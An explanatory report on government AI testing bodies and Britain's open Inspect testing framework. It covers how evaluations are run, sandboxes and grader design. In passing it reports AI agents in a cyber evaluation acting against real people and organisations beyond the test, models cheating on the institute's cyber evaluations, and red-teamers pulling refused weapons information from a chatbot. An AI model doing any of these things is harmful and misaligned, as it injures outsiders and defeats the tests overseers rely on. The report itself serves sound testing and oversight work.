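# Government red-teaming services and open testing tools for AI developers

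## What government AI testing programmes offer and how they began

Government AI testing programmes test artificial intelligence systems for the companies that build them, or help those companies do the testing themselves. Britain, the United States, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and the European Union all have one in some form. Nearly all date from 2023 or later. Several of the bodies in charge took the name "AI safety institute", which has become the general term for a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, whatever its official title. Outside the European Union, participation is mostly voluntary. A company agrees to a test, or downloads a free tool, and decides for itself what to release.

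### The vocabulary, with a bank's chatbot as the example

A bank that wants a chatbot on its website almost certainly rents the underlying model, the trained program that turns a customer's question into an answer, from a company such as OpenAI or Google. The bank then adds instructions and its own documents about fees and mortgages. This makes it an application developer, a company that builds a product on a model, usually one made by someone else. The most capable general-purpose models of their day are called frontier models.

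Before the launch, the bank's staff might ask the chatbot 500 questions about overdraft charges and count the wrong answers. This is an evaluation, meaning any structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The bank could then turn those questions into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and use it to compare three rival models.

Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which testers act as adversaries and try to make an AI system fail or cause harm. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. A bank might hire someone to pose as a fraudster and spend a week trying to get its chatbot to reveal another customer's balance or promise a loan rate the bank does not offer. The bank would learn little about how the chatbot handles dishonest customers from its score on questions about overdraft charges. Red-teaming also tests the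 chatbot's safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. The model's maker may have trained it to refuse certain requests, and the bank may have added a filter that blocks any answer containing an account number.

If the hired fraudster gets a balance out of the chatbot, the fault may lie in the model's training, in the bank's instructions, or in the way the bank connected the chatbot to its customer records. The bank can fix the last two, but only the model's maker can retrain the model. Similarly, some government programmes deal with the handful of companies that make frontier models, and others with the far larger number that build on them.

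### Why a developer might want an outside tester

AI developers know their own systems better than outside testers do, and the large companies employ their own safety teams, but those teams work for companies that want to launch their products. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created Britain's AI Safety Institute, said that companies should not mark their own homework. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, added that developers' safety research at the time followed no common standard of quality or consistency, and that nobody outside the companies could verify the results.

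Outside testers also find safety problems in AI models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report republished in Malaysia's The Star, described major safety gaps in every leading model that the British institute had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, even though both companies already had people working on safety controls.

Private firms can provide outside testing too, but the British department argued for a government role chiefly on grounds of secrecy and independence. Testers need very sensitive knowledge to judge whether a model's answer would really help somebody build a weapon, and the department argued that only governments can run such evaluations. A public body is also free of commercial pressure, whereas a private tester may depend on the companies it tests for its next contract. The paper further suggested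 that the institute, as a trusted public body, could pass on information that rival AI firms cannot share with one another because of competition law and worries about intellectual property.

Secret knowledge is a good reason for governments to test AI, but it applies only to a narrow range of risks. The bank doesn't need classified information to test for fraud. It lacks skilled testers, a decent set of test questions, and some idea of how much testing is enough. A government can help with these too, because it can pay once for a tool or guide that thousands of companies then use. This is a separate service with a different justification, and a country may provide one of the two well and hardly provide the other.

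AI safety institutes do something like car crash testing, but for the most part they cannot set standards. The American road safety agency runs cars with dummies inside them into walls, shares the results with the public and then prescribes national standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, explained. The British institute's founding paper said that the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. It also warned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a model can do.

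### Three forms of support

The best-known form is the expert test, in which government specialists examine a company's model. It usually begins with pre-release access, meaning that outside testers can use the model before the public can. The specialists measure what the model can do in dangerous fields such as hacking or chemistry, and a red team attacks its safeguards. In May 2026 a reporter watched four of the British institute's experts work on a commercial chatbot until it gave them weapons information that it had at first refused to provide. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the reporter that the institute normally then shares its findings, and the company tries to fix the fault and reports back. The developer gets free work from people it might struggle to hire. In return, the government learns what new models can do before the public does, which was the institute's original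 purpose. Its mission, according to its founding paper, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity".

Other programmes publish software, guides and test data so that developers can run their own tests, and never see the product. Britain's institute gives away a testing framework called Inspect, and Singapore offers a toolkit called Project Moonshot for products built on language models. The US focuses on guides. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. Free materials can reach any number of companies, but developers are again checking their own work, since they run the tests, read the results and decide whether to tell anyone.

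Testing services open to ordinary companies fall between these. Someone other than the developer does or supervises the testing, and the customer can be a company without a frontier model, such as a bank or a hospital supplier. These services are newer and more scattered. Singapore has paired companies that use AI with specialist testing firms, and the European Union funds facilities where companies can try out AI products for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities. The nearest equivalent in the United States may be a NIST programme that Bennet (2026) reported in July in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. The programme will test and compare the performance of AI models in specialist fields, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety, but it is not a safety check that any company can book.

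### From Bletchley Park to the present

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the speed of progress had surprised even them. The government set up a small team, which was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. On 26 October 2023 Sunak announced that the team would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, as the technology secretary reported in a letter to the House of Lords (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*).

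The launch followed on 2 November, the closing day of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and leading AI companies agreed to work together on safety testing. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised tests of frontier models, including open-source ones, before and after release, and announced testing partnerships with the United States and Singapore. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind welcomed the plan. Their support was important because the institute had no power to make the companies hand over their models.

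A day earlier, on 1 November, the Biden administration had announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists its tasks, which included developing standards for testing models and ways to authenticate AI-generated content and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

Singapore began earlier and with a different aim. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency for the digital economy, released a testing toolkit called AI Verify in 2022 and set up the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023 to develop it openly with companies. The agency intended the toolkit for businesses that wanted to show their AI products were fair and reliable, with little focus on catastrophic misuse of frontier models. In 2024, the government also made a research centre at Nanyang Technological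 University the country's AI safety institute.

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, within a public agency for information technology, and that September the institute published guides to evaluation and red-teaming. In May 2024, as a second summit began in Seoul, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced plans for a global network of institutes. South Korea opened its own institute that November, with an office for policy and outside cooperation, another for evaluation, and a research laboratory. The institute says it will also help domestic AI companies become competitive and enter the global market. The European Union's AI Office, also set up in 2024, differs from the other bodies because it has a law to enforce, the EU's AI Act.

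In 2025 both of the original institutes dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not address bias or free speech, although its founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the early priorities. On 3 June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The new centre was to study "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, and guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. Its listed tasks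 no longer included work on discrimination or content authentication.

The tone in Washington changed more than the services available to developers. CAISI stayed inside NIST and still tested models under voluntary agreements. But in both countries, the institutes narrowed the range of harms they focused on. The bank's most likely problems, wrong answers and unfair treatment of customers, are now outside the main work of both institutes.

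In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The American body, CAISI, then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond any human one, but the "SI systems" on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are the same commercial products as before, and the mission there is almost word for word the 2025 text. Evaluations that the centre published before the change still carry the name CAISI.

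| Body | Parent | Founded | Main offer | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2023 | Expert tests of frontier models; free testing software | None to compel access |
| CAISI, now CAISSI (United States) | Department of Commerce, through NIST | 2023 | Expert tests for national-security risks; guidelines | None to compel access |
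| AI Verify Foundation (Singapore) | Infocomm Media Development Authority | 2023 | Free tools; testing schemes for companies | None |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | 2024 | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming | None |
| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | 2024 | Evaluation, research and help for Korean companies | None of its own |
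| AI Office (European Union) | European Commission | 2024 | Guidance on, and supervision of, general-purpose models | The Commission can evaluate models and fine their makers |

The last column has been slow to change, even as alarm about AI has grown. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites American developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order expressly disclaims any intention to create a licensing regime. In Britain, the government would need an act of Parliament to gain the power to demand access.

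### Four views of what governments should provide

People who favour public testing disagree about which kind should take priority. Some think governments should test the strongest models themselves, because those models pose the gravest risks and only the state has the secret information needed to judge them. Others want governments to publish good tools and let developers do the testing, since no institute could examine every product. A third group puts ordinary companies first and wants services that the bank in the example could use. These positions are compatible, and their supporters differ mainly in emphasis. For instance, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the British institute rely less on early access to frontier models and do more to build a domestic industry of testing firms, with Inspect as its common tool.

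The remaining view is that testing should be required by law. Most of the programmes are voluntary, so this would be a change, and supporters have to say who would do the tests, what would count as a pass, and what should happen to a model that fails.

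## The case for government experts testing the most capable models

People who want governments to test frontier models themselves start with the two arguments behind Britain's institute: companies should not assess their own models, and only the state has the secret knowledge that some tests require. Rishi Sunak called such assessment "the job of democratic institutions" in a New York Times interview that The Star republished.

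At least one large developer accepts the argument that government experts have secret knowledge that testing requires. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that tests for national-security risks depend on expertise "uniquely held" by the American and British institutes and the agencies they work with. Microsoft was not a neutral source, since it published this as it announced agreements with both institutes. Still, it has its own red team and no obvious reason to understate what that team can do.

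Outsiders can't easily check the argument that classified knowledge improves government testing, because governments cannot publish the tests that would best demonstrate it. The cyber tests that the two governments have published seem to draw on ordinary professional skill, and one of the benchmarks came from Carnegie Mellon University.

There is better public evidence that a government tester can run the same tests on rival companies' models. Companies choose which benchmark scores to announce, and they have an incentive to choose flattering ones. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science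 questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

A faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the gap, because CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not quietly drop the tests on which the Chinese model did well. This matters because CAISI has a stake in the results. Its mandate includes protecting American companies abroad, and in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

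A shared tester can also track the whole industry over time. The British AI Security Institute measures how long a cyber task the best models can complete 80% of the time, based on the hours an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A company could run the same tasks on its competitors' public models, but not on their unreleased ones.

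### How an engagement works

An engagement begins with a voluntary agreement. The American institute announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms, which cover tests before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. Before adding the three companies, CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

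Britain makes its own agreements with developers. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a December 2025 research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft dated the same day as the American announcement. Some of this work is more like shared research than inspection. Microsoft and the American side plan to jointly develop better adversarial testing methods, and the British partnership includes a study of how chatbots respond to people in sensitive situations.

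An agreement does not guarantee that testers will receive a particular model. By the time OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models on 22 September 2026, the White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep them from British testers until American officials had examined them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico). Washington dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The British institute therefore needs the goodwill of American companies and, in practice, the tolerance of the American government.

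After agreeing to a test, the developer gives the testers a model and some material about it. Rozen and Godoy found in *What we know about US stress tests* that the details vary by company. Anthropic gave CAISI both released and unreleased models, with documents on their known weaknesses and safety mechanisms. Google DeepMind promised its proprietary models and data. OpenAI was working with CAISI on GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for defensive security work. British testers, however, do not learn how companies train their top models, according to The Star.

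Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. An ordinary chatbot will probably refuse a tester's request to break into a network, and the refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done it. A criminal who got around the safeguards could use the model's full capabilities. Testers therefore measure dangerous capabilities on a version with reduced or no safeguards, and they attack the safeguards on a version that still has them. A model that is very good at hacking may still be reasonably safe to sell if its safeguards hold.

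CAISI can bring in evaluators from across the American government for the tests. It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, whose experts on AI and national security come from several agencies and regularly give feedback on the evaluations. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, but NIST lists only "unclassified evaluations" among those that CAISI leads. In June 2026 an executive order assigned the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified cyber benchmark, as Senator Ted Budd (2026) noted in a letter to the White House. If classified knowledge is the best reason for the state to test models, that reason largely supports testing by the NSA, and CAISI's own contribution is its relationship with the companies.

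Government testing is itself risky because it involves having powerful models attempt attacks. During a routine cyber evaluation by the British institute in 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) took sustained action against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute disclosed the incident, and in October it described changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained.

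Testers usually give their results to the developer in private. The British institute shares much of its research only with the companies and certain government agencies. There are good reasons for this. Attackers could follow a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard until someone fixes it, and few companies would lend out an unreleased product if their competitors could read the findings.

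The drawback is that outsiders can hardly judge the work. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but outsiders can't tell whether these were all long investigations or included many quick benchmark runs. The recent model assessments on NIST's public list are all of Chinese models. In late 2024, by contrast, the British and American institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Budd wrote his letter because of reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. CAISI published again the following month, on a Chinese model.

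The developer then decides what to fix. Anthropic, for instance, said it had patched weaknesses found in its work with CAISI. The developer reports back to the testers, who can try again, but the agreements provide only for "voluntary product improvements", and the developer doesn't have to wait for a second round of testing before it launches.

Fixing a fault is generally more useful before a model is released. South Korea's institute has evaluated 42 models, about as many as CAISI's published count, but all were already public, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* The country has no legal or institutional channel for inspecting a model before release. A Korean tester who finds a serious fault can still tell the developer, but customers will already have been using the product.

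### The British test of Mythos

The best-documented recent test is of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it feared that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The testing may have taken longer than six days, since the institute later called it "pre-deployment testing".

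The test included "capture-the-flag" exercises, a standard way to train security professionals. The model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve hidden text, the flag. Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level exercises. Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

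Each of these exercises tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to combine many. The institute had therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines spread over four sub-networks. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring its surroundings to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) in each attempt.

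Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, and it succeeded in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all attempts. The next best model, Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

Press accounts have also given a figure of two in ten, but for another company's model. Money Today reported it for an unnamed OpenAI model, presumably GPT-5.5, the second model to finish one of the institute's simulations. In May the institute reported three in ten for GPT-5.5.

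By then the institute had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the network in six attempts out of ten. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems, in three attempts out of ten. The April version had failed that test after getting stuck in the parts involving ordinary office computers. Anthropic had not launched a new model in between. A government that tests a model once, some weeks before its release, may therefore be testing a weaker version than customers eventually get.

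### How to read a score on the simulated network

The institute concluded from the April result only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access and told it to attack. That is a serious finding, because many real companies have networks like these.

The simulation is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Nobody is defending it, and it lacks the security software such a company would have. A model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so it can act carelessly in ways that would soon get a human intruder noticed. The designers also made sure that a route to the end exists, which a real attacker cannot count on. For these reasons, the institute would not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

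On the other hand, the score probably understates what the model can do with more resources. Mythos was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and the institute expected it to do better with a higher limit. Because the errors run in opposite directions, simply raising or lowering the score wouldn't correct it.

Ten attempts are also very few. By a standard calculation, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The difference between two and three successes therefore means almost nothing, and even the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The average number of steps compares models better because it also uses information from failed attempts.

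The 20 hours are the institute's estimate of how long an expert would need, so the result does not show that Mythos beat an expert in a timed contest. The failure rate of seven in ten is not very reassuring, because an attacker could afford many attempts. A full attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85 at list prices. On a real network, though, each failure might alert the defenders.

A capability score also doesn't measure how easily the public could misuse the model, which depends on its safeguards and on who can get access. It doesn't predict how much damage will follow, either. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, some sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe, even though the model roughly matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair point against the more alarming interpretations of the score, but a few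 months without a catastrophe are weak evidence about what criminals will eventually do with such models.

The tests are also becoming less useful. GPT-5.5 and Mythos came close to a perfect score on even the longest of the institute's shorter cyber tasks, so those tasks could no longer measure how much better the next model was. The institute has found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It is now building simulated networks with active defenders, which should make high scores harder to get and the results easier to apply to real companies.

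After testing Mythos, the institute urged organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs. This advice was not new, but it came with evidence about a model that almost nobody else outside Anthropic had been able to examine. Such early warning is probably the clearest benefit of state testing so far for people who do not build frontier models.

### Models that anyone can test

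Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download them. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, so these tests are also the main way Western governments examine Chinese AI.

Much of the work aims to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose makers keep the weights private. The British institute treats the gap as time to prepare. A closed model's maker can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Until open-weight models catch up, defenders have time to repair the weaknesses that today's closed models can find.

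In the summer of 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older on short cyber tasks, but only one nearly seven months older on the simulated networks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, whereas CAISI had put it eight months behind. These figures don't really conflict, since CAISI's also covers mathematics, science, software and abstract reasoning. But a politician who quotes a single "gap with China" is choosing one of several estimates.

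Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but it did not keep refusing. A full-length attempt on the 32-step network also cost only an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which made less progress.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Without the weights, the testers had to use a hosted version, and the hosting arrangements meant they could run only some of their tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 took over the 32-step network in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

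The gap was wider on ExploitBench, the Carnegie Mellon benchmark, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The most serious attacks let an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models produced such an attack for 20 of 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 produced none.

| Model | Full takeovers of the 32-step network, out of 10 | Average steps | Reported by |
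|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 | AI Security Institute |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 | 22 | AI Security Institute |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | – | AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | – | AI Security Institute |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 11 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 | UK AISI and CAISI |

In the joint test, the American models ran with their safeguards switched off, unlike the versions on public sale. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 was worse at hacking in this comparison, but it may not be the safer product, because an ordinary criminal might get more help from a weaker model that cooperates than from a stronger one that refuses. Only three months after Mythos became the first model to finish the network, a company outside the voluntary agreements had a model that could sometimes finish it too.

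Most of the later steps of an engagement don't apply to open-weight models. Testers can still report a fault, and the developer can fix it in the next version, but the copies already in circulation will keep it. The main readers of a report on such a model are therefore companies considering using it. CAISI has published findings of this sort since 2025, including an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. Senator Budd defended the practice, saying it helps American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The bank with the chatbot can read CAISI's findings on DeepSeek's model, though it will never see the private report on a frontier model from OpenAI or Google.

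It could even repeat some of the work. CAISI used a component of Inspect, the free British testing framework, to test DeepSeek's model as an agent. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the public benchmarks on the same software.

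## The case for free testing software, and how Britain's Inspect works

A government team can examine only a small fraction of the AI systems that people use. The British institute tested more than 30 frontier models in its first two years, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) had already acknowledged that the institute lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model and would choose by estimated risk. A bank's chatbot will never be a priority, but the bank can run its own tests if the institute publishes its testing software.

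Shared software also makes scores easier to compare. Every benchmark needs code that puts its tasks to a model, and small choices in that code, such as the wording of the instructions or the number of attempts, change the score. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, JJ Allaire, the engineer who created Inspect, described organisations that each kept their own private code for the same benchmarks, duplicating work and leaving the code unreviewed. If a start-up and a government use the same code with the same settings, a difference in their scores probably reflects the models.

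Supporters also argue that openness lets outsiders check the work. Allaire (2024) wrote in *Case Study* that independent researchers could review the platform's methods, which would help to persuade sceptical policymakers. Outsiders can only partly check the institute's own testing, because it keeps the details of its methodology confidential to stop developers from preparing their models for the test. They can confirm that Inspect calculates scores correctly, but not that the institute asked OpenAI's model sensible questions.

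The institute published Inspect on 10 May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter or resell the code. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), ministers called it the first AI safety testing platform that a state-backed body had released for wider use, which is true only if Singapore's older AI Verify doesn't count. The institute now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded, and work continues at a fast pace. The release history in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists ten new versions in September 2026 alone and another on 7 November.

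### One test item from question to log

Inspect is a Python library. A tester writes a short file that defines a dataset, a solver and a scorer, then starts the test with one command. In a simple example from the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* guide, the tester asks a model whether there is a file named "bar.txt" in the current folder.

The dataset is a table with one test item per row. The row in this example holds the question, the correct answer ("Yes") and a small file named bar.txt that Inspect puts in place before the test begins. A tester can load the table from a spreadsheet file or a public online collection.

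The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the reply. In this example, the model needs a tool to access the folder, so the solver also provides one.

A tool is a function that Inspect runs at the model's request. This one takes the name of a folder and lists its contents. The model writes a request, Inspect runs the function and returns the result, and the model can then answer or make another request. A capture-the-flag exercise has the same parts, but its solver is an agent that keeps reasoning and calling tools until it submits the flag or reaches a limit.

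Inspect runs the listing command in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. By default this is a container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own files. Each test item gets a new container, so nothing the model does during one item can affect the next. Inspect runs outside the container and sends commands into it. The institute chose this design so that only what Inspect started would happen inside.

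The scorer then compares the model's answer with the correct one, in this case by checking whether the word "Yes" appears. Finally, Inspect logs the question, the model's messages, its tool calls, the correct answer and the score.

The log matters because a model that guessed "Yes" without looking at the folder would get full marks on this item, and only the log would show that it had never used the tool. The opposite error is also common in real testing, where an agent can fail because its tools are broken and so look less dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of its agent tests, in which staff found refusals and faulty tools.

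When someone corrects a score by hand, Inspect keeps the original score beside the new one and records who changed it and why, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* guide. An auditor would find this useful, although the company keeps the file and could withhold it.

### What the software leaves to the tester

Inspect does not warn testers that a model can pass the question about bar.txt by guessing. A sensible tester would add items in which the file is missing, but would have to think of doing so. Critics of free tools can fairly say that choosing the questions is the hard part, and that the software gives no guidance on it. The UK AI Security Institute's own advice on question-and-answer tests supports this view. Its staff follow a five-step process to write these tests, and it says that the quality of such a test "hinges on the questions it asks". For a full assessment,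 the institute always combines these tests with other methods, such as longer tasks or controlled trials with people.

The tester must also decide how tightly to isolate the model. If the tester supplies no settings, Inspect creates a container without internet access. But custom settings replace all the automatic ones, so a tester who writes settings to limit the container's memory, and forgets to repeat the ban on network access, gives the model a connection to the internet. A web-search tool works even with the ban in place, because it runs outside the container.

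The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, released in August 2025, adds stronger options, including full virtual machines for high-risk tests. With the accompanying guide, testers separately consider which tools the model may use, how well the host computer is protected, and what the model can reach over a network.

The institute's own accident in July 2026 shows why network access needs to be considered separately. The agents that acted against real people and organisations did so without breaking out of their environment. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, as was then normal in its cyber tests, and they misused it in 10 of 122 runs. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual traffic and contained the problem within about an hour. A small company that copied the same settings might have had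 nobody watching the traffic. The institute now requires a reason for any internet access and is introducing live monitoring.

### When a model marks the answers

Word matching can score an answer like "Yes", but many questions have no single correct wording. One of Inspect's practice questions is how to store passwords for a login system. The reference answer is "strong hashing algorithms with salt like Argon2 or bcrypt", which a good reply could phrase in many ways. Inspect can send the question, the reply and the reference answer to a second model, the grader, which returns "C" for correct or "I" for incorrect.

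Using a model to grade answers is much cheaper than hiring people, but it introduces its own errors. If the tester doesn't name a grader, Inspect has the model under test grade its own answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* guide shows how to choose a different grader or make the test stop if none is set.

A separate grader can still be wrong. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the institute, noted that graders have shown mixed reliability and may be systematically biased, depending on the subject and the type of answer. Some favour a particular style of writing. Others rank answers inconsistently, putting A above B and B above C, but C above A. The paper proposes a statistical framework for measuring these effects.

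Graders also read text that the tested model wrote, so a model could try to influence its own grade. In its standard instructions to the grader, Inspect marks off each piece of text with a random code and says to treat everything inside as material to grade. It generates the code only after the model has answered. Borderline answers can still get different grades each time they are graded. The tester can reduce this variation by turning down the randomness in the grader's output or by using a panel of several models. A panel's grade counts only if more than half of the graders agree.

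Inspect had grading panels before it had this majority rule. Earlier versions accepted the most common grade, so two companies that run the same test on different versions may get different results. Anyone who publishes a score should also publish the version number and the name of the grader.

Answers that go ungraded cause a subtler problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four items: one correct answer, one wrong answer, one crash during scoring and one grade that Inspect could not read. If the tester has allowed the test to continue after errors, Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, based only on the first two. This is reasonable when the failures are random, but in a safety test they may not be, because graders have safeguards too. If those safeguards stopped a grader from processing the most harmful answers, those answers would be left out of the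 calculation and the model would look safer than it is. Inspect records how many items went unscored, and a reader should ask for that number along with the rate.

### Ready-made tests and the Engineering Playbook

Writing good tests is difficult, so the institute also gives tests away. It launched the Inspect Evals collection in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact, which runs AI safety projects, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. The collection had more than 90 evaluations by September 2025 and now has over 200. They cover coding, mathematics, general knowledge and cybersecurity. Some test safeguards, including one that checks whether attackers can trick an AI agent into leaking data.

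Tests of agents used to take a long time to set up, but a tester can now start one with a single command. Running them still takes a good computer, since the maintainers recommend 100 GB of free disk space and a few tests need up to 32 GB of memory.

The quality of the collection has been uneven. In 2025 Arcadia Impact, which then maintained it under contract to the British institute, asked donors for $50,000. It reported that users did not fully trust the code and were running their own checks, which duplicated effort. Those who had sent feedback included six people at the British institute and two at CAISI. Some tests crashed, and others failed without anyone noticing, for example because a tool was badly configured or a model had found a way to cheat. Most of the original authors were researchers who had not written their code for anything as serious as testing models before release.

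Arcadia Impact had asked for funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff. The institute's contract paid for 1.2, and private donors supplied the $50,000. Openness had helped users find the faults, but fixing them still required funding. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) lists a London non-profit, Generality Labs, as the current maintainer. It now accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance, and asks everyone else to report problems and send their logs.

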